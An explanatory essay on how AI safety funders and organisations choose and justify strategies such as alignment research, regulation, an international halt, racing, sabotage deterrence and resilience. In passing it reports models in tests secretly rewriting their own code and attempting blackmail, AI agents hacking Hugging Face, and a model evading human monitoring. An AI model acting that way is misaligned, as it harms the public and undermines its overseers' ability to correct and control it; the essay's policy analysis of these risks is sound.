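# How AI safety organisations choose their strategies and publish their reasoning

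## Who chooses, and with whose money

Some charitable funders, research groups, companies and government bodies are trying to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. They can pay for research into making AI systems behave as intended, test systems before public release, campaign for regulation or a halt to development, or build defences against people who would use AI to do harm. Money and people committed to one approach are unavailable for the others, and nobody has a reliable way to find out which works best. The organisations have to choose anyway, and some publish their reasons.

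### The catastrophes and the vocabulary

Extreme misuse is the use of AI by a person, group or state to do harm on a huge scale, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking banks and power supplies. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, points out in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that OpenAI placed its model GPT-5 at the "High" level of its own scale for biological and chemical misuse. Coefficient Giving also cites a survey in which specialists and practised forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey. The fivefold rise is a forecast that no data on epidemics yet support or contradict.

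Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals that nobody responsible for them chose, and that people cannot stop or correct them. In artificial tests, models have secretly rewritten their own code or tried to blackmail their designers. Smith (2026) recounts in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a real company that software developers rely on.

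Another danger is that change comes too fast for governments and labour markets to keep up. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, has warned of "a slow-moving tsunami" that hollows out low-paid work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. This danger is harder to identify than a pandemic or a rogue system because no single event would mark it.

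Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that critics find the severe risks speculative, and that a neighbouring community, AI ethics, concentrates instead on issues such as discrimination, transparency and the distribution of power.

People who worry about catastrophe often have in mind transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition concerns only effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Solving alignment would not eliminate misuse, because even a perfectly aligned system can do terrible things for a user who intends them.

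A threat model describes how a particular catastrophe would come about, including who or what acts, with which abilities, and past which defences. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a project should reduce risk. For example, MATS is a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. In its theory of change, a funder pays for the programme, the mentors train the researchers, the researchers take safety jobs in companies and government institutes, and their work makes AI systems less dangerous. MATS is an example of field-building, which means recruiting and training people and starting organisations, rather than doing research or policy work directly.

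MATS also shows how much of such a chain the evidence usually covers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder made its first grant to the programme, $250,000, in 2019, when it was a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These figures support the middle of the chain, but the last step, from more researchers to less dangerous systems, remains an assumption.

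### Funders

Coefficient Giving is the most important private funder for this subject. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011, and their foundation, Good Ventures, is still its largest source of money. It can decide which people and groups get funded years before a government would. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start, was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but Redwood did receive a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and it is hard to think of a commercial customer who would have paid for the early work.

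A funder of this kind cannot make a developer delay a model or a parliament pass a law, and its own grantmaking has limits too. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff think are outstanding. Coefficient Giving gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. In policy work, a large funder can also be the wrong source of money for a project it likes. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, a group working on European policy benefits from European donors, and many grantees want no single funder to supply more than a minority of their budget.

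The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that holds 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). On paper, this lets it choose who oversees a leading AI developer, which no ordinary charity can do. Its grant programmes cover life sciences, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", according to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* by Bret Taylor, who chairs its board. The resilience programme, run by a co-founder of OpenAI, initially covers the safety of children and young people, defence against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. Only some of the Foundation's grant-making therefore concerns catastrophic risks.

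Besides these two, smaller funds such as Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors and make grants independently of Coefficient Giving. Regranters work on the same scale or a smaller one. They are independent people or bodies who receive a budget from a donor and choose the final recipients. Small funds cannot support a large organisation for years, but they can notice things that a large funder misses. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and says it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work. Because grantees limit their dependence on any one source, a dollar from a small donor can also let them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

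### Those who do the work

Research and advocacy groups choose what to study and what to argue for. Some of them predate the large funders. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 the institute turned to countering the risks of such a system. It never built one, but its connections helped others to try. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff recount this as part of the sector's history. It suggests that a group can set its own research agenda and still have little say over what follows from it. Such a group also cannot insist on access to a company's systems. Redwood could examine the July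 attack because OpenAI asked it to.

AI developers decide what to train, how to test it, and when to release it, and everybody else is trying to influence those decisions. No developer can decide for its rivals, and who decides within a company depends on its share structure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, control 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single special share, and that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either, so the founders and the trust can put safety ahead of profit if they want to. But the company still has to pay for about $895 billion of purchases and leases it has committed to, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

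The United States, Britain and several other countries have government institutes for AI safety. They can test models and do research, and philanthropy has funded some of their tools. Coefficient Giving supported Cybench, a test of hacking ability from Stanford University, and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to look for biological risks. Berger complains that the institutes struggle to keep their staff. Their findings can inform a decision to stop a release, but legislators would have to pass a law before those findings could stop one. In September 2026 President Trump rejected new federal regulation and instead agreed a framework with AI executives for outside auditors and stronger internal controls. Anthropic has since presented a draft bill that would let the US government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according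 to The Business Times.

### How much money there is

Funding figures for this field mix up money spent, money promised, and the market value of shares that their owners may one day sell. These three amounts differ enormously.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Most of it went to causes other than AI, such as global health, farm animal welfare and housing reform, while technical AI safety grants came to $157 million. In September 2026 Smith reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a total of about $450–750 million for AI safety and security.

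The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, without saying how it will divide the money between them. In the spring of 2026 Taylor expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. The Foundation's shares in OpenAI are worth far more than the pledge. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued them at about $220 billion in May 2026. Olson put them at $130 billion in October, but that figure implies that all of OpenAI is worth $500 billion, well under half the valuation the company was by then seeking from investors.

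Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the shares opened at $111.50 before falling back, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Five days later they were below $83, the Swedish site Dagens PS reported in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. OpenAI has not listed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in September of an "ill-advised moment to go public", Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had cut the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

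Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, values at $112 billion at the offer price. The company plans to put a further 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, and the only use it has singled out for the fund is AI's effect on jobs. It also matches its employees' gifts of shares. Grantmakers do not hold any of this as cash. Dagens PS notes that the founders can revoke their pledges and that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

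Most of the headline estimates come from Ransohoff's essay, which estimated that the two listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would amount to $37 billion, which KSL repeats as an "at least" figure. *Charitable wealth new AI money should be spent on beauty*, a column in DT Next, cites her upper figure of $100 billion a year. Berger told Smith that the lower sum was equivalent to four or five Gates Foundations, and to less than 10 per cent of American giving. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* found the 10 per cent rate reasonable but stressed that the total could fall anywhere in a wide range, because it depends on the share prices of two volatile companies. Events in the weeks since seem to support this, as one listing is late and the other company's shares are below their offer price.

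Even if the estimate is badly wrong and only 1 to 2 per cent of the $37 billion goes to AI risk, that would equal everything philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024. The field's budget could plausibly double in a year or two, with the extra money coming from new donors who made their fortunes from the companies that AI safety organisations want to restrain.

### Why experience is a poor guide

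Most charities can find out roughly how much good they are doing. In listing its achievements of the past decade, Coefficient Giving says its health grants have saved over 100,000 lives and its animal welfare grants have improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals. For AI safety, it says that it "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do important work. This is an honest description, but it covers what went into the effort rather than the results. According to Campos and Schiff, the reason is that some of the harms in question may only appear in the future, so nobody can study them now to learn which strategies work against them.

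Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a weak test of whether a safety project works. Suppose a project cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, which would be an excellent return on almost any budget. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is about 91.4 per cent with the project and 90.4 per cent without it. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1 per cent likelier if the project works than if it does nothing, and somebody who began with even odds on the project working would still have nearly even odds afterwards. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence may come too late to be useful, since people who have lost control of their AI systems cannot go back and fund a different portfolio.

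AI progress and smaller incidents offer some feedback. Berger told Smith that the last couple of years of AI progress make the early grants "look quite prescient", and the Hugging Face attack suggests that his colleagues were right to expect trouble of this kind. They could still be wrong about the remedy. Redwood's part in the investigation shows that its expertise was in demand, but whether its methods would contain a far more capable system is still an open question.

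With so little feedback, funders rely on expert judgement, and the experts disagree about what the problem is. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded, held that aligning a highly capable AI would be extremely hard and that AI progress would at some point accelerate sharply. If they are right, little matters except solving alignment in time or not building such an AI. Critics replied that only a minority of the two institutes' members had a background in technical AI research, and that their concepts might not fit real systems. If progress is more gradual, testing, regulation and defences against misuse look far more worthwhile, because there is time to learn from mistakes.

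Agreement among funders would not settle which strategy is best either, because people who learned the subject from the same writings may agree for that reason alone. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", with shared roots in a few online communities and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Individual forecasts can be wrong too. Berger concedes that for several years running he half-expected AI progress to slow down, and that colleagues who predicted faster progress did better than he did. His organisation now says that it has no single theory of change for making AI go well.

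A funder in this position faces its decisions in a fairly natural order, though it may have to revise the early ones. It first needs to know what strategies are available. Somebody then has to describe the promising ones clearly enough that an outsider could find the weak step, and estimate whether each project would help, do nothing or make matters worse. Next, the funder must divide the budget and decide whether staff, a panel or an independent grantmaker has the final say on a grant. It must also decide which of its reasons to publish and what to do when critics respond. Finally, it has to ask whether the whole set of strategies would still make sense if one of its main assumptions turned out to be false.

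## The strategies on offer

Most ways of reducing the risk from AI make the systems safer, limit the damage they can do, or stop people from building the most dangerous ones. Garfinkel (2023), in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, called these safety knowledge, defences and constraints. These categories still cover most of what funders pay for. They fit less well with a debate that has become more prominent since then, about which country should get the most powerful AI first and what its rivals would do to prevent that.

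### Making the systems safer

Alignment researchers study how training gives a model its goals, look for goals that nobody intended, and test ways to correct them. If they succeed, a developer can build a very capable system that still does what its users ask. This work can prevent a catastrophe only if researchers solve the problem before anyone builds a system that can resist correction, and if every leading developer then uses the solution, even if it is expensive.

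In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who belong to a policy team at MIRI, think safety researchers will run out of time. They write that nobody can properly inspect a model's motivations, or knows how to even in principle. In their view, the necessary progress may take decades, while systems capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s.

Optimists answer that AI will do much of the research itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this reasoning, although they oppose the conclusion that developers should hurry. Results from weak models may not hold for strong ones, so researchers need strong models to study. Strong models can also work as researchers. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. But people would have to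 trust the automated researcher before its work had shown them how to make such systems trustworthy. They could check some of its results by hand, but probably not all.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants are one large source of support for this strategy. Another is the Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute set up. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI's contribution took the fund past £27 million. OpenAI reasoned, sensibly, that its own methods might stop working as systems improve, so somebody outside the company should be studying the alternatives.

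Testing and monitoring can start without a scientific breakthrough. Before a model is released, testers try to find out whether it can deceive its supervisors or help somebody make a pathogen or break into a network. Monitors then watch how it behaves in use. This work produces information but doesn't make the model itself less dangerous, so the risk falls only if a developer, a customer or a government acts on the information in time.

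The information also has to be good enough to act on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently inaccurate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model can sometimes evade human monitoring. But a poor test can still be useful when it finds a dangerous capability. A model that produces working instructions for a weapon has shown that it can, whereas one that produces none may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Government safety institutes and AI developers do most of this testing.

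### Rules for developers

A developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Regulation reduces this disadvantage by making every company in the market take the same precautions. It works if legislators can say which systems are dangerous, officials can check compliance, and foreign companies that face no such rules don't take over the market.

Companies can also promise to take precautions that no law requires. Such promises can take effect sooner than a statute, but companies can drop them just as quickly. OpenAI committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on aligning very capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke this commitment, and the company disbanded the team in 2024.

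Red lines are thresholds at which developers or governments must respond forcefully. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over them, and even supporters saw that it is hard to choose what should trigger a response. "Autonomous self-improvement" is close to the danger that worries them, but nobody knows how to measure it, and a strict reading might cover ordinary programming tools. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a system could stay below it and still be dangerous.

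Lawmakers in other fields often deal with this by using vague terms. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that words like "reasonable" are common in law and still restrain people. But courts have had thousands of cases in which to work out what "reasonable" means, and AI regulators may face a serious case before they have had many others to learn from.

Anthropic's draft bill defines the harm, in casualties and damage, instead of the capability, so officials would still have to predict which model could cause it. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary auditing, and Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning an AI race with China. Having to report incidents or admit an auditor would reduce an American company's lead very little, so competition with China is a weak argument against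 such rules, though a much better one against stopping AI development.

### Stopping together

An international halt would forbid everyone, including the United States and China, from developing AI beyond a certain level of capability. Barnett and Scher think this is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They accept that governments do not want a halt yet, so for now they ask states only to build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional machinery for a halt, and to decide later whether to use it. A halt might last decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could proceed safely.

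Enforcing a halt depends mostly on controlling computer chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and which few companies can make. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) discusses monitoring these chips, pausing their production worldwide, and restricting the use of existing models. It aims to leave consumer computers alone, but notes that this might not last if advanced models had already spread or if better algorithms let people do dangerous work with little hardware. A halt on data centres might therefore hold for a decade or two and then require controls that few people would accept, which is why many supporters see it as a way to gain time for alignment research. Timing also matters, because governments that wait for a disaster will have more hardware and more capable models to control.

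Critics say governments would cheat. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field). The American Enterprise Institute replied that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan for superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment.

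*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to answer the argument that an AI race is unavoidable. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. In the model, pausing can be in a state's own interest if that state thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough.

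A simpler version of the model shows why. Take two equally capable states, and let victory be worth 1 and defeat 0. A state that races against one that pauses always wins, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states get −C. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15C, which beats 0.5 only if C is below about 2.3. So a government that thinks loss of control would be three times as bad as victory would be good has no reason to race if its rival pauses. If the rival races, the government does better by racing too, because it faces the same danger either way and racing gives it a chance of winning. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable, and the outcome depends on whether the two governments trust each other.

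In the full model, the leading state may pause while the weaker one races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain, as does doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Racing is most tempting when the two states are level. That would make a halt harder to achieve now, since Hendrycks and Khoja report an estimate that the United States and China are only months apart.

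Roussel and colleagues have shown that self-interest does not rule out a halt, but they have not shown that either government values the risks as the model requires, or that inspectors could detect cheating. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, whose polling found that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding, but support for the aim does little to show how many would accept the inspections.

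### Getting there first

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, who builds it could matter a great deal. Supporters of a national lead want a state they trust, nearly always the United States, to develop the most powerful AI before its rivals and then use its position to set the rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that this strategy rests on four assumptions: artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible soon; controlling it gives a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everybody else; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other state is already racing or soon will be.

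They describe the supporters' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither state races, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. The numbers only express an order of preference. Opponents dispute the assumption behind that order, that coming second is worse than a race between two hurried developers.

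The opponents mainly argue that a race makes the other catastrophes more likely. A hurried developer has less time to notice that its system has the wrong goals. A rival that expects to be permanently dominated has a reason to start a war while it still can. Even if a country wins the race, a few officials might control and misuse an extremely powerful AI. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for an American project. It would have to stay ahead, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any hardware or software limits, keep control of its systems, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid a seizure of power at home. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each challenge, it would meet all seven about a fifth of the time. The chances are not really independent, since a long lead would help with several challenges, but a plan with this many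 necessary steps needs very good odds on each.

Supporters can reply that safeguards are easier to impose on researchers in a single project than across several competing companies, and that refusing to race achieves nothing if China races anyway. The second argument depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alibaba's announcement is some evidence to the contrary, though a company's investment plan is not a national project. China's behaviour also depends partly on America's, because an American decision to race would give China a reason to follow.

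The academic critics' agreement should count for less than it seems to, because Leonard Dung co-wrote all three papers, one with Rendall, one with Roussel and one with Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The people on the other side have more power. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

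### Threatening sabotage

A rival that feared this outcome might act to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from this possibility and propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that makes a bid for domination through AI should expect other states to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could begin with hacking and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

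Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence is already feasible. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, many developers have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human oversight. Such research could give one state an enormous lead or leave no state in control.

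The name suggests a comparison with nuclear deterrence, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference as a formula. Suppose that a nuclear first strike would gain a state V if it worked, with probability π, and bring destruction D if it failed, and that the attempt takes resources worth I. The state breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, V must be more than 102. If the victim can nearly always retaliate, so that π is one tenth, V must be more than 910, so a state that can retaliate can safely wait.

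The loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate in this way. If the winner's system is aligned, the winner dominates, and if it is not, both states are ruined, so waiting no longer protects anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja make the fair reply that MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) never relied on retaliation, because states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. But sabotage works only if states see the danger in time. One critic, David Abecassis, expects that autonomous research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. Nobody has seen the process happen, so a government choosing this strategy would be betting on the slower projections.

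Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raise another objection. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up in response to a threat or ignores the threat and suffers sabotage, so it has no obvious reason to give in. The reply is that a defiant state must spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which slows its research, and that its defiance reveals its intentions to everybody. This seems right, but it describes delay and warning more than deterrence.

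In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that rivals could rely on sabotage as they rely on a nuclear response. They also question whether one state could get far enough ahead to justify sabotage. If no state could, the case for racing is weaker too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* has two other parts, which are easier to accept without believing in MAIM. Nonproliferation would keep terrorists from getting chips and models that could help them. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The three authors present the combination as an alternative to leaving developers alone, to a moratorium, and to a bid for monopoly. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has promoted the strategy to policymakers.

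### Preparing society

All the strategies so far try to control the people who build AI. Another strategy is to develop defences that protect everybody else, whoever builds it. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called one version "defensive acceleration". He argued that people should speed up technologies that favour the defender, such as vaccines and secure software, so that these stay ahead of weapons.

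The OpenAI Foundation has made a much broader case. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, a 2026 essay, Zaremba compares AI with fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet. These general-purpose technologies changed society as a whole, and each brought dangers that institutions were slow to deal with. Zaremba thinks AI needs a collection of protections like those developed for earlier technologies, and he calls this resilience. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity reached Manhattan in 1882 and caused fires and electrocutions. Some cities debated giving it up, but insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code eventually made it safe enough for a child to use.

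An OpenAI co-founder writes that the company's early team believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical alignment problem. He says alignment remains critical, but "we now believe it is only one part of the puzzle". As AI spreads across industries and countries, he writes, society will also need independent research, public infrastructure, coordination between companies, and new kinds of expertise.

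The programme begins with four areas. In biology, the Foundation favours defences that work against any pathogen, since nobody can know which one an attacker would design. These include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, along with limits on who can obtain dangerous materials and expertise. In cybersecurity, it plans to help organisations that matter to society but cannot afford the protection that large companies buy. Its work on the safety of AI models covers alignment science, independent evaluators, and public infrastructure for checking that models behave safely in use. The fourth area is AI's impact on young people, and the Foundation will start by funding independent research on learning, development and human relationships. AI's effect on jobs is part of the same agenda but has a separate programme.

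Zaremba reports that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. In 2024 it disbursed about $7.6 million for all purposes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The $130 million, which includes research on young people, is equal to between a sixth and three-tenths of the estimated total that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

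The historical comparison is less reassuring than Zaremba suggests. He says the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies is speed, since resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades. But people learned to handle both by suffering disasters and rebuilding afterwards. This could work for AI fraud or a series of moderately harmful cyberattacks, but protections against an engineered pandemic that killed a large part of the population, or an AI system that nobody could switch off, would have to work the first time.

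Barnett and Scher object to defensive acceleration for a related reason. Some technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against, and their main example is biological weapons. The defender has to protect hundreds of millions of people from an attacker who needs only one working pathogen. The Foundation's preference for defences against every pathogen is a reasonable answer, because clean air and good masks work without identifying the threat, though somebody still has to install the equipment and make the masks before the attack. Masks and software patches would presumably achieve little against a superintelligent system with its own aims, so resilience can at best be part of a strategy.

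It is also the strategy that requires the least of AI developers. They can support it without delaying any models, and the Foundation is a large shareholder in one developer. This doesn't make the work less useful, and Zaremba's programme does include the safety of the models. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation also announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had joined its board. But none of the four areas includes slowing or stopping AI development.

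OpenAI has taken up the idea of defensive acceleration. In May 2026 it announced, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, that vetted developers and American government partners would get access to a specialised biology model, and described this as support for the approach. The Straits Times reported that in September the company committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for essential services, starting in the United States.

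### Finding the people

Field-building works only by helping the other strategies. In *Framing AI strategy*, Stein-Perlman (2023) treats it as something that lets a community carry out its plans better. Coefficient Giving's support for MATS is the obvious example. The Alignment Project also does some field-building, by offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million to people in fields such as economics, cryptography and cognitive science who might otherwise never work on AI safety.

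Training people has the advantage that they can later change what they work on. A researcher who joined to work on alignment can move to testing or government if alignment looks hopeless, whereas money spent on masks can't be redirected. But training takes time. If transformative AI is three years away, a student who needs two years of training will have one year to contribute. Some recruits will also take what they have learned to companies that are racing to build AI. Bringing capable people into the subject can speed up the technology, as when MIRI introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor.

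### Published comparisons

Convergence Analysis, a research group, compared three theories of victory, each describing a lasting safe outcome and a way to reach it. A moratorium would prevent AI development beyond a certain threshold. An "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI or an agency equipped with one, would enforce safety on everybody else. Defensive acceleration would keep protection permanently ahead of attack. The group does not choose between them. It finds the moratorium clear in purpose but hard to enforce. The leviathan would solve the enforcement problem, but any mistake in building it could be permanent. Defensive acceleration might work better alongside another strategy than alone, partly because people cannot always tell in advance whether a technology will favour the attacker.

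Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios, rate how much of each kind of risk would remain in each, and choose among them. The "Light-Touch" scenario is roughly the present arrangement, with private companies and little government intervention. "Lock-in", one of the risks, means the world gets stuck with a harmful regime or set of values.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
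| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher based these ratings on their own judgement, and they seem to have assumed that a halt actually happens. They list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" as drawbacks, but neither affects the ratings. A funder can only pay for an attempt at a halt, which might fail or might produce a treaty that only the more honest states obey. The table is therefore more useful for deciding which outcome to prefer than for deciding what to fund next.

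They also expect the world to move from one scenario to another. For example, rivals who threaten sabotage need to watch each other's projects, and inspections that begin for this purpose could grow into an Off Switch. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope that deterrence will lead to agreements that states can verify. The two sides disagree more about how dangerous the intermediate stage would be than about where it should lead.

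Leonard Dung's *Evaluating approaches for reducing catastrophic risks from AI* (2024) compares kinds of work rather than whole futures, which makes it closer to the choice a grantmaker faces. Dung judges an approach by its chance of success, how much good it would do, how well it avoids harm, and its useful side effects. He applies these criteria to alignment research, research on when advanced AI will arrive, policy research, halting or slowing AI research, and controls on computing power. He finds strengths and weaknesses in each, gives no overall ranking, and concludes that many of them complement one another.

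### What each strategy assumes, and which ones collide

Much of the disagreement between supporters of these strategies comes from their views on how much time is left, how hard alignment is, and whether rival states can work together.

| Strategy | Time available | Difficulty of alignment | Cooperation between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Enough to finish before systems can resist correction | Hard enough to need work, but solvable | Little, if all leading developers adopt the results |
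| Testing and monitoring | Can start now, but must keep pace with new models | Dangerous behaviour shows up in tests | Little at first |
| Regulation and commitments | Often years for a law, less for a promise | Developers are able to meet the standard | Some, if foreign rivals are close |
| Halt or slowdown | Enough to set up inspections, after which it gains more | Too hard to solve at the current pace | Very high, above all between the US and China |
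| Lead for one state | Short, and racing makes it shorter | Solvable in a hurry | None from rivals, provided they do not attack |
| Deterrence | Months of warning before a breakthrough | Leaves the problem unsolved, but may buy time | Low at first, more once inspections begin |
| Defences and resilience | Years to build and install protections | Solvable by other means, or misuse is the main danger | Low, though epidemics cross borders |
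| Field-building | Years before recruits contribute | Any, with more value if it is hard but solvable | Little |

A funder can support several of these strategies at once. Testing helps regulators, and better knowledge of where advanced chips are would help with a halt, with deterrence and even with a national project. Other strategies work against each other, and a funder that supports both sides may spend money on each and achieve nothing.

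Racing for a lead and negotiating a halt are the clearest case of strategies that conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing state as one that avoids restricting itself and tries to slow its competitors. A government that does this while proposing a treaty gives its rival good reason to think the treaty is a trick. In the simplified model above, a halt holds only if each side expects the other to pause, and racing destroys that expectation.

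Racing also leaves less time for alignment research, even if the stronger models it produces are useful to study. An early halt gives alignment researchers more years but deprives them of the advanced models that some of them were counting on for help. People using such models to find software flaws or design vaccines lose them too.

Deterrence conflicts with several other strategies over how secure AI projects should be. Barnett and Scher observe that sabotage requires projects with defences strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for a rival government to get in. Regulators, safety researchers and supporters of a national lead all want developers to protect their models against every thief, including foreign intelligence services. Better protection makes theft less likely, but it also makes it harder for a rival to monitor a project or to stop it without bombing it.

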